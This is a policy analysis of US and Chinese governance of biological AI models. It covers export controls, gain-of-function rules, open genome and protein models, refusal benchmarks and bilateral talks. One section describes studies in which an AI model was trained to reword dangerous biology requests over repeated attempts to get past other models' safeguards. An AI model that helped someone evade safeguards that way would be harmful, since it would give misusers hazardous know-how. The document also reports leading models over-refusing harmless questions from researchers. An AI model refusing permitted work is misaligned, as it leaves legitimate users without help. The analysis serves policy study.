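On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The department's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of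 Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Neither account gives biological risk as a reason, so the suspension does not count as restraint on biological grounds.

State AI laws are binding, but legislators wrote them with chatbots in mind. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it counts expert-level help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk. However, it applies only to general models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 used the same threshold. Evo 2 would need about 44 times its training computation to reach it, and even then it might not qualify as general. These laws can therefore cover a chatbot that explains virology without covering a specialised model that writes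 genomes. They also face pressure from the federal government. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* notes that a December 2025 executive order concerned federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

Controls on training data would reach biological models more directly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with tighter controls on types of data that could contribute more to a dangerous ability.

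The US government is well placed to apply such a scheme. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that it owns, helps fund or contributes to many of the databases that biological models depend on, including some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. The government could attach conditions to access without regulating AI companies.

But nobody can recall data that people have already downloaded, so tiers would work best for results that scientists have yet to produce. The gain-of-function ban may help a little, because an experiment that reveals which mutations make a virus spread more easily also produces data for training a model.

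### Which explanations fit both decisions

The administration's attitude to China was much the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why research rules became stricter while model rules disappeared. A more careful version of the race explanation is that officials think competing with China matters much more in AI than in dangerous virology. That fits both decisions, but it does not explain why officials saw the two fields so differently. The other explanations must account for most of that difference.

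COVID-19 accounts for much of the difference on the research side. The order invokes the pandemic, and Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* treats the lab-leak theory as the order's main rationale. The subject was still disputed when the final policy came out. Nextgov reported that Anthony Fauci, who had helped lead the government's pandemic response, faced a contentious Senate hearing the next day. For officials who believe that COVID-19 started in a laboratory, gain-of-function research has already killed millions of people. No AI model has been linked to a comparable event. The pandemic therefore explains the ban well, but it gives no reason to repeal a reporting rule.

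Early studies gave some grounds for thinking that the evidence of harm from models was thin. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which attack plans made with a language model were no more viable than others. Later results look more worrying. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. All these results concern general-purpose models, so they don't show whether a genome model above 10²³ operations is dangerous.

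The reporting rule only collected information, and thin evidence is an odd reason to stop doing that. The administration acted on pathogen research without requiring firm proof, even though the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed.

The research policy requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to check all their proposed and ongoing life-sciences work, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year. Biden's reporting rule involved less paperwork, since it only asked a small number of companies for reports. An administration that objected to paperwork as such would have kept the reporting rule and dropped the research policy, so a general dislike of red tape doesn't explain the different treatment either.

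It makes more sense to look at who has to comply. Universities carry most of the burden of the research ban, and they depend on the agencies that impose it. AI companies bring in investment that the White House takes credit for, and they have visibly influenced policy. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of Executive Order 14409 in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. That draft gave the government 90 days of early access. According to BGR, some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and Trump signed an order with 30.

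I would apply this explanation cautiously. The bargaining was over frontier models and cybersecurity, and many developers of biological models are academics without much of a lobby. The companies also disagree among themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and answer to a government agency.

Public opinion might matter too. A survey experiment could present the same AI limit to two random groups, mention China to only one of them, and measure the difference in support. A large effect would be some evidence of how members of Congress might vote, but weaker evidence about these two decisions, which the president and his agencies made without a vote.

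The remaining possible explanation is legal authority. The government can attach conditions to its own grants without a new law, which made the research ban easy to impose and explains why it covers only federally funded work. A president has no similar power over a private company's model. But a lack of authority cannot explain the repeal of the reporting rule, because Biden had already imposed that rule under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

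It cannot explain the exemption for computational work either. Federal grants support both computational and laboratory research in academic biology, so the administration could have required a safety review before grantees built or published the most hazardous models. The July policy was the obvious place for that requirement, but the exemption depends on who takes part rather than on what the model can do.

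The race with China fits best here, since officials who wanted to protect American AI while keeping China out would write such a rule. But they might also have reasoned that a design harms nobody until someone makes it, and that the ban and DNA screening would both apply at that point. The policy does not give a reason, and either one would have been enough to produce the rule.

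## Whether unrestricted models fill the gap

The case against limits on American models depends on the prediction that Chinese developers will supply whatever American developers hold back. Companies have restricted few biological AI models, but rivals have tried to copy some of the restricted ones, so the prediction can be partly checked. Anyone can already download a capable Chinese general-purpose model, so the test for those models is how far they trail the best American one and how readily they answer dangerous questions.

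### How quickly others reproduced AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and drugs. DeepMind kept the code and weights private and let outside scientists use the model only through a website, which capped daily predictions and prohibited commercial use. The company had consulted biosecurity experts, but its main stated reason for the restriction was commercial, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the model to develop drugs. The case is therefore weak evidence about restrictions made for safety, but it does show how long a restricted biological model can go without an equivalent.

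An alternative to AlphaFold 3 appeared in less than four months. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released HelixFold3 for academic use at the end of August 2024, and Chai Discovery, a start-up in San Francisco, released Chai-1 in September. In November a team at MIT published Boltz-1 with its training code and a licence that allowed any use, including commercial use. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described its own version, Protenix, in a technical report in January 2025. DeepMind itself released AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024 and offered the weights to academics who applied for them.

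Chai Discovery, Baidu and the MIT team each said their copy was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Chai reported that its model placed drug-like molecules correctly in 77% of cases on a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

Chinese developers filled the gap, but Americans did so at almost the same time. Both were able to because DeepMind had described its method in detail and because the main training data, the protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, are public. If the US government had forbidden American teams to publish such models, Baidu's would still have been available, under a licence that would do little to deter a criminal. The ceding-ground argument holds up well in this case. But if Baidu had released nothing, DeepMind's restriction would have lasted only a few weeks longer, because it was voluntary and did not bind Chai Discovery or MIT.

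### A genome model without a close Chinese equivalent

With genome models, by contrast, an American developer published the leading model openly. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after President Trump repealed the reporting rule that might have covered it. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, lists Evo 2 at 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), which makes it one of the largest models built for biology. The developers trained it on roughly nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to Chan and colleagues, but left out viruses known to infect humans.

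The obvious Chinese counterpart to Evo 2 is Genos, which the Shenzhen genomics company BGI and the research institute Zhejiang Lab released in October 2025, also with open weights. Its largest version has 10 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Evo 2. Genos was trained on several hundred human genomes, so its data excludes viruses that infect people, along with bacteria and every other non-human organism. This seems to follow from its purpose of interpreting human DNA rather than from concern about weapons. Genos would be of little help to someone who wanted to design a virus.

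Genos would not have replaced Evo 2's weights if the Arc Institute had kept them private. Because the weights are public, Chinese scientists can download them, and nobody in China needs to supply a substitute.

A Chinese developer could probably build an equivalent of Evo 2 if it wanted one. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs in the high millions of dollars. Evo 2's run of 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore cost roughly $20 million, which a large technology company could easily afford. Epoch AI also thinks that progress in biological models depends more on data than on computing power, and Evo 2's training data came from public databases. Chinese developers have built bigger models of other kinds, such as xTrimo, a protein model with 100 billion parameters from the Beijing company BioMap. The lack of a Chinese equivalent probably has more to do with priorities,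 and with Evo 2 being free, than with ability.

Further training can sometimes restore an ability that a developer removed from an open model, so anyone who downloads the model, in any country, could produce an unfiltered version.

It is also unclear how much a would-be attacker gains from a model like this today. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which Evo 2's output failed to reproduce important features of real genomes, such as their large-scale organisation. In other work, the model produced working viruses that infect bacteria, but only ones closely related to known viruses. A Chinese model built in the same way would probably have the same weaknesses, although later models may overcome them.

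### How many biological models carry safeguards

AlphaFold 3 was an exception, because developers seldom restrict biological models at all. To find biological models released since September 2024, Epoch AI searched three research databases, which returned about 34,000 candidate papers. It then used language models to pick out the papers that introduced a biological model and record the details, producing a list of 1,196 models. Staff reviewed the 72 most notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

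Only 3.2% of the models, or about 38, had any documented safeguard. More than half of those were frontier language models, which Epoch AI included because they can answer questions about biology. Of the frontier language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the others, or about 17 of nearly 1,200. Epoch AI recorded only whether safeguards existed, not whether they worked.

Developers had published the weights of about 23% of the models, the code needed to run 58% of them, and the training data for 46%. Most of the models are small, so a skilled user with the data and the method could often train a copy. Only 3.8% were available solely through a programming interface, which gives developers the most control.

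A second survey, the assessment of 57 leading tools mentioned earlier, rated how dangerous they are. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, chose them from 1,107 tools they had identified in 76 countries. They considered what each tool could do, how someone might misuse it, how easily people could obtain it and how mature it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools received a "Red" rating for high concern and 15 an "Amber" rating, which means they need individual follow-up. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

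The Red tools would be natural candidates for a narrow limit. Most were already fully open source, but a limit could still cover their successors. Its value would depend on whether each tool has an unrestricted equivalent, which neither survey was designed to measure. The number of open models is a poor guide, because open tools for designing drugs cannot replace a restricted tool for predicting how a virus will mutate.

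Epoch AI's data also make it harder to treat the United States and China as separate suppliers, one restrained and the other not. The two countries together account for most of the models, but universities built the great majority, and 29% of the models with known developers came from collaborations between countries. About one in five models started from an existing one, most often ESM-2, a protein model from the American company Meta, which developers used as the basis for 58 others. If American groups stopped publishing such models, some foreign developers would have to build their own base models first, although they could keep using those they had already downloaded.

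These figures are incomplete. Epoch AI knew the developer's institution or country for only about 72% of the models, and it had little information about models that drug companies build for their own use. Its search may also have missed work published only in Chinese.

General-purpose AI systems might substitute for restricted biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading AI companies, warns that these systems may learn to approximate restricted tools from published papers, public datasets and open software. They might also help users recover abilities that a developer had filtered out. Chan and colleagues describe an early example of a general-purpose system doing a specialist's work, in which Claude designed new proteins to bind to chosen targets and laboratory tests confirmed that they did.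 If this continues, an American chatbot could undermine an American limit on biological tools without any Chinese involvement. The company running the chatbot could refuse such requests, so the limit would also depend on safeguards on general-purpose models.

### How far Chinese general-purpose models trail

ChinaTalk claims that leading Chinese models are comparable to Western ones on tests of dual-use biological ability but have much less effective safeguards. The article does not name the evaluation behind this claim, and the evidence on ability differs a great deal from the evidence on safeguards.

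The US government's comparisons of Chinese and American models mostly measure abilities outside biology. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with leading American models. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest advantage in software engineering and cybersecurity. On 1 May 2026 CAISI published results for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model was about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

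CAISI estimates this lag with a method inspired by the statistics of school examinations. It combines a model's results on many tasks into a single level of ability, then finds when an American model first reached that level. One of the benchmarks, FrontierScience, includes biology problems alongside physics and chemistry. But the eight-month figure covers all subjects, so a model could be further behind in virology than in mathematics, or not behind in virology at all.

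*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reports a smaller gap, with closed models leading open ones by only about four months. The two figures come from different tests and sets of models, so they do not strictly conflict. The difference still matters because, in the earlier break-even example, a limit is worthwhile if the lag is eight months but not if it is four.

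Published scores can also overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test. The agency had written the test itself, and neither model could have seen it. American models can benefit from leaked questions too, but the result is still a reason to distrust a claim of parity in biology that rests on public benchmarks alone.

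The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint test by the British and American governments, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but helped with them without refusing. For this comparison, CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. Ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on, so an attacker might find the weaker model more useful. The same reasoning applies to biology, because what a misuser can get from a model depends on both its ability and how readily it complies with harmful requests.

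### Which models refuse dangerous questions

There is better evidence about models' willingness to answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and should answer the other 144, which are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. The researchers put each question to each model ten times, each time in a single message and without trickery. Three smaller AI models then judged whether the reply contained what the user had asked for.

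Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, more than any other model. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest, at 5.6%. Newer Chinese models refused somewhat more. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each refused less than 30%. The strictest open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was American and refused only 47.1%.

However, a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of how often its models refuse dangerous questions. Models from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about one in ten. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model from the top-ranked company, each refused less than 30%. Someone looking for a compliant model in 2026 could therefore find one from outside China. The strictest models were recent, closed and from companies that had worked specifically on biological safeguards.

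Companies can also change a hosted model's behaviour within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May and again in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it still answered nearly all the harmless questions. The rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, made by Elon Musk's xAI. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. Google could make its improvement because it still controls Gemini, whereas DeepSeek can't change the copies of V3.1 that people have already downloaded.

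The researchers also tested how much a user could gain by trying several models in turn. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. In terms of willingness to answer, one permissive model is therefore nearly enough to supply every misuser. The argument that an American limit is pointless unless China has one too rests on that assumption. The result also means that an agreement among most developers would achieve little if it did not cover one capable model.

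But a model that answers a question may still get it wrong. Marshall and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, and they describe the results as an upper limit on the information a user could obtain. DeepSeek-V3.1 might answer almost everything and get the hardest parts wrong. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark, although the researchers say the funders had no part in designing it or analysing the results.

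The strictest models also refused some harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%, while most models answered more than 98%. The refusals were concentrated on subjects close to the dangerous ones, so they would mainly affect people such as virologists and biosecurity researchers. This is the most concrete sign in these tests that safeguards could drive legitimate users to models such as DeepSeek, but Gemini's improvement suggests that many of these refusals are avoidable.

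Another benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), produces a different order. The paper argues that refusal rates misrank models on questions about biological research. A model that refused everything would rank first but be useless to scientists. On the benchmark's leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 appears to have an overall refusal rate of 95%, higher than Claude Opus 4.7 at 91%. DeepSeek R1 and the American model Amazon Nova Pro are both at 0%. Kimi K2.6 thus looks very strict in this test and lax in the other. The two tests use different questions, and a model can refuse much ordinary research while answering questions it should not, so neither test alone supports a general statement about Chinese models.

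### When users try to get past the safeguards

A person with bad intentions is unlikely to give up after one refusal. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, published in July 2026 by Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested how 14 Chinese and American models respond to repeated attempts. The researchers trained an AI model to reword dangerous requests so that other models would comply, and gave it up to 18 attempts at each task. They counted an attack as successful if another AI model, GPT-4o, judged any of the replies dangerous.

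They began with 100 specialised tasks. For four of the models, their results can be set beside the refusal rates for direct questions.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous questions refused (Marshall and colleagues) | Specialised tasks on which attacks succeeded (Shanghai laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 95% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67% in May, 52% in July | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Less than 30% | 100% |
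| Kimi K2.6 | Open | Less than 30% | 100% |

The two tests gave similar results for these models, even though teams in different countries designed them. The Shanghai laboratory also had no obvious motive to make Chinese models look bad. The results are good evidence for the second half of ChinaTalk's claim, that leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones.

On a second set of 200 broader tasks, attacks succeeded on every task against ten of the 14 models, on 66.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on 59.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. If a persistent user can get past the safeguards of the strictest American models more often than not, withholding those models' weights protects less than their refusal rates suggest.

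The exact percentages warrant caution for several reasons. The researchers trained their attacking model partly on data from the same collection that supplied the 100 specialised tasks, which may have made it unusually good at them. They relied on one AI judge to decide what was dangerous. Their success rates also don't reflect that a company hosting its own model can notice repeated suspicious requests and close the account.

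The paper's summary overstates its experiments by saying that tests confirmed that selected designs could be physically produced. The Shanghai laboratory later explains that it did not make the hazardous proteins, for safety reasons, and its evidence about those designs comes from computer analysis. This evidence shows that the models answered requests they should have refused, but it does not show that the answers would have worked.

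### From test scores to misuse

Some tests come closer than others to measuring what an attacker would need. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares three that companies have used. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge of the kind found in textbooks. LAB-Bench covers general laboratory work and relies on published information. Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test far more informative than either, because it covers practical know-how that virologists usually pick up in the lab. A Chinese model could therefore match an American one on WMDP and still be of little use to someone whose experiment had failed.

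A good score on the virology test falls short of showing that a model can help someone make a weapon. In the randomised trial described earlier, novices with access to language models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better in the laboratory than novices without it. According to Chan and colleagues, a later analysis disputes the reassuring interpretation of this result, on the grounds that people overestimate how much hands-on skill the work requires. If that analysis is right, the availability of a permissive model matters more than the trial suggests.

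The effect of an unrestricted model also depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues expect a lone attacker to gain information but still be short of skill and equipment. People with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. An organised group can combine its members' skills. A state gains less in relative terms because it already has experts. The person most likely to benefit from switching to a less guarded model is therefore someone with moderate training who cannot get expert help elsewhere, rather than an amateur or a Chinese military scientist.

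A would-be misuser has to choose between a better model that usually refuses and a somewhat worse one that usually complies. Marshall and colleagues argue that the leading model's 96% refusal rate matters far less if a comparably capable model with a 6% rate is easy to obtain. This argument depends on the two models being comparably capable. DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the 6% rate, came out in August 2025, and the best American models have improved a great deal since then. If the American models can now solve problems that DeepSeek-V3.1 cannot, their safeguards still keep that extra capability out of a misuser's reach.

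That protection is a delay, and each new guarded model renews it. If permissive open models stay six months behind the guarded frontier, a misuser has only what the best models could do six months earlier, as long as the leading companies keep guarding each new model and their rivals do not catch up. The delay helps little unless someone uses the time, for example if suppliers of synthetic DNA improve their screening or the companies warn governments about what their newest models can do.

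The prediction about Chinese suppliers therefore looks partly right and partly misleading. Chinese developers publish general-purpose models that are fairly close to the frontier and have light safeguards, and an American limit would not remove them. But American and European developers have published such models too. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. They note that Meta released its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. A federal rule would at least close off those sources, and their existence doesn't show what China would do if the United States had such a rule.

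None of these studies observed a real attacker choosing a model, or measured how much worse off that attacker would be with the second-best choice. Researchers could get closer to an answer by repeating the laboratory trial with harmless organisms and three groups of volunteers: one with the best American model, one with the best freely available Chinese model, and one with only the internet. If the first two groups did equally well, keeping the American model from misusers would achieve little. A large advantage for the first group would directly measure what the American model's safeguards protect.

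## Cases of one-sided and shared restraint

The ceding-ground argument assumes that an American limit achieves little unless China adopts one too. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Both supporters and opponents of restraint can cite what followed as evidence.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive work, such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins. The decision did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. The army had destroyed the stocks by 1973.

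Nixon's reasons were largely military. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which made them hard to use in a war. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that it would use them if anyone attacked the country with germs. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that a rich nuclear power had the most to lose if mass killing became cheap, and that an American programme would show weaker countries how to do it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open. Nixon also faced protests over chemical weapons and the Vietnam War, and the renunciation let him answer critics without giving up the tear gas and herbicides American forces were using there.

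Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was one cause of the treaty that followed. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone in the summer of 1969, before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover chemical weapons too, and dropped that demand only in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The United States lost nothing by supporting it because it had already renounced the weapons.

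The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no leader in Moscow admitted the truth until Boris Yeltsin did in 1992. Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the convention still has no means of verification and that past violations have gone unpunished.

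Opponents of restraint conclude that a rival will cheat if nobody can check. Supporters can reply that the United States did not restart its own programme even after learning of the Soviet one, which suggests that Nixon's reasons were sound whatever the Soviets did. Both conclusions are fair, but neither supports making American restraint depend on a Chinese promise, since the Soviet Union made its promise in a binding treaty and broke it at once.

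American restraint also did nothing to remove the Soviet danger. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence may have made it worse by feeding Moscow false reports that a secret American programme was continuing. If he is right, the United States undermined the example it was setting.

A civilian AI model differs from a weapons programme in its benefits and in how much control a president has over it. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers considered nearly useless in war, so the United States lost almost no competitive position. A model that designs proteins may help produce medicines and earn money, and limiting it would give up some of these potential benefits. Nixon also controlled the programme directly and could order the army to destroy the stocks, whereas a president has much less authority over private developers and cannot recall model weights that people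 have already downloaded.

The 1969 case most resembles biological AI in Meselson's concern about spreading knowledge to others. An open biological model could give small groups abilities that only a large laboratory once had, and the United States would have as much to lose from that as it did in 1969. The case therefore supports limiting a narrow class of hazardous models with little legitimate use more than it supports limiting biological AI in general.

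A limit on open release is also harder to cheat on than a weapons ban. The Soviet program Biopreparat could pass off its weapons work as vaccine research for years, but a developer cannot publish a model in secret. Washington would soon know whether Chinese companies were respecting such a limit. A state could still build a dangerous model for its own use, but a limit on release would not be meant to prevent that.

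### What binds Chinese laboratories and companies

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. Its main domestic statute is the Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021. The legislature considered a first draft in October 2019, before the COVID-19 outbreak, and the pandemic then made the law more urgent.

The law sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires official approval or registration for the riskier kinds. It also prohibits individuals from buying or possessing equipment and biological agents on a control list, and requires institutions to register their purchases. Article 63, which ChinaTalk quotes, requires government departments and the military to monitor the creation and transfer of organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that someone could use for bioterrorism. It does not require DNA suppliers to compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences,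 check customers or refuse sales. According to ChinaTalk, parts of the law could plausibly serve as a basis for DNA screening.

China does not mandate synthesis screening. Mehta and Hopkins describe the country as the largest market without even national guidance on screening.

Chinese policy on AI and biology consists mostly of statements. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, produce and use biological weapons. It recommends that developers exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. This is threat framing, and the biosecurity page of the American AI Action Plan raises much the same concern. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The weak safeguards on leading Chinese models suggest that its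 advice has had limited effect so far.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 are also voluntary. They set out ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct, including managing research risks, training, and care in publishing results. Tianjin University developed them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. Chinese and American specialists agreed on the text even though relations between their governments were poor. Building on this work is harder now that the US government refuses to fund life-sciences research in China.

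Some Chinese DNA suppliers already screen orders and customers. In 2017, BGI, the Shenzhen genomics company that helped build Genos, joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to this screening. GenScript, a large supplier with much of its business in China, and Tsingke Biotech are also members. No Chinese law required them to join, and they probably did so partly for their reputation and for access to foreign customers. But the consortium depends on members' dues and voluntary cooperation, and ChinaTalk points out that it cannot force other companies to screen or penalise those that evade the rules.

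It is unclear how much of the market this voluntary screening covers. ChinaTalk reports that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen their orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) finds that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Both can be true if a few large companies hold most of the capacity, but an attacker would need only one supplier that doesn't screen. ChinaTalk puts China's share of suppliers at about 34%. If that share applies to the list of 700, China has around 240 suppliers, of which BGI, GenScript and Tsingke are only three.

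China sometimes restricts what its developers can offer foreigners. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. The proposal was not about biology, and a Chinese spokesman attacked American export controls on the day of the report. Still, the proposal weakens the assumption that Beijing will always let its companies release whatever American companies hold back.

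### Official contact between the two governments

In a speech at the United Nations in September 2025, President Trump blamed the pandemic on reckless experiments overseas and announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention through an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Stewart counted this among the speech's few coherent parts. Trump argued from the need to prevent a catastrophe and did not suggest that the United States had to beat China in biotechnology.

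He did not explain how the system would work. Software could perhaps search publications, trade records and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme, but Goldsmith notes that legitimate drug and medical research can hide such work. To tell the two apart, the system would probably need information from inside laboratories, which governments would have to agree to provide. In 2001 the United States itself rejected a draft inspection agreement for the convention, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets, and an AI system would raise the same objection.

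American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. A year after Trump's speech, trade negotiators from the two countries discussed AI again in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold its next round in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

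The short official US and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither mentions biology or defines "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether a dangerous biological design or a suspicious DNA order would count as an incident.

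It is unclear whether the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described the round as due that month, but no confirmation that the delegations met seems to have followed. In the article, the law professor Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

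The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* cites the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

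There is no public evidence that biology was on the agenda in September or November. The Straits Times includes bioweapons among the risks that concern both countries, but that is the newspaper's own description. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". American developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so an exchange about testing could easily include the subject.

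Unofficial talks have gone further. R. David Edelman has spent seven years in one such US–China dialogue, on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, he discusses biological risk as a concern the two countries share. Participants in these talks can explore ideas before officials are ready to, but they cannot commit their governments.

The official contact took place despite the competition. In one interview, Bessent said both that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more room to approve talks. If he is right, feeling ahead makes a government more willing to talk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any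 discussion of restraint is a concession. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The two governments disagree about where to negotiate wider rules. A Chinese spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A plan that depends on a new global agency would therefore struggle from the start.

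### Cooperation with and without a promise

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In the first, which it calls contingent cooperation, each side's restraint makes sense only if the other side holds back too. Arms control often works this way, because a country that disarms while its rival secretly rearms ends up weaker. Each government therefore needs the other's promise and a way to verify it.

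In the second kind, demonstrated cooperation, the two governments act in parallel. Each takes steps it already wants to take for its own reasons and lets the other see them. Neither side relies on the other's promises, so a broken one does less harm. Matt Sheehan, a researcher quoted by ChinaTalk, expects the most important actions on AI safety to be domestic for now, with little more than light coordination between the two countries.

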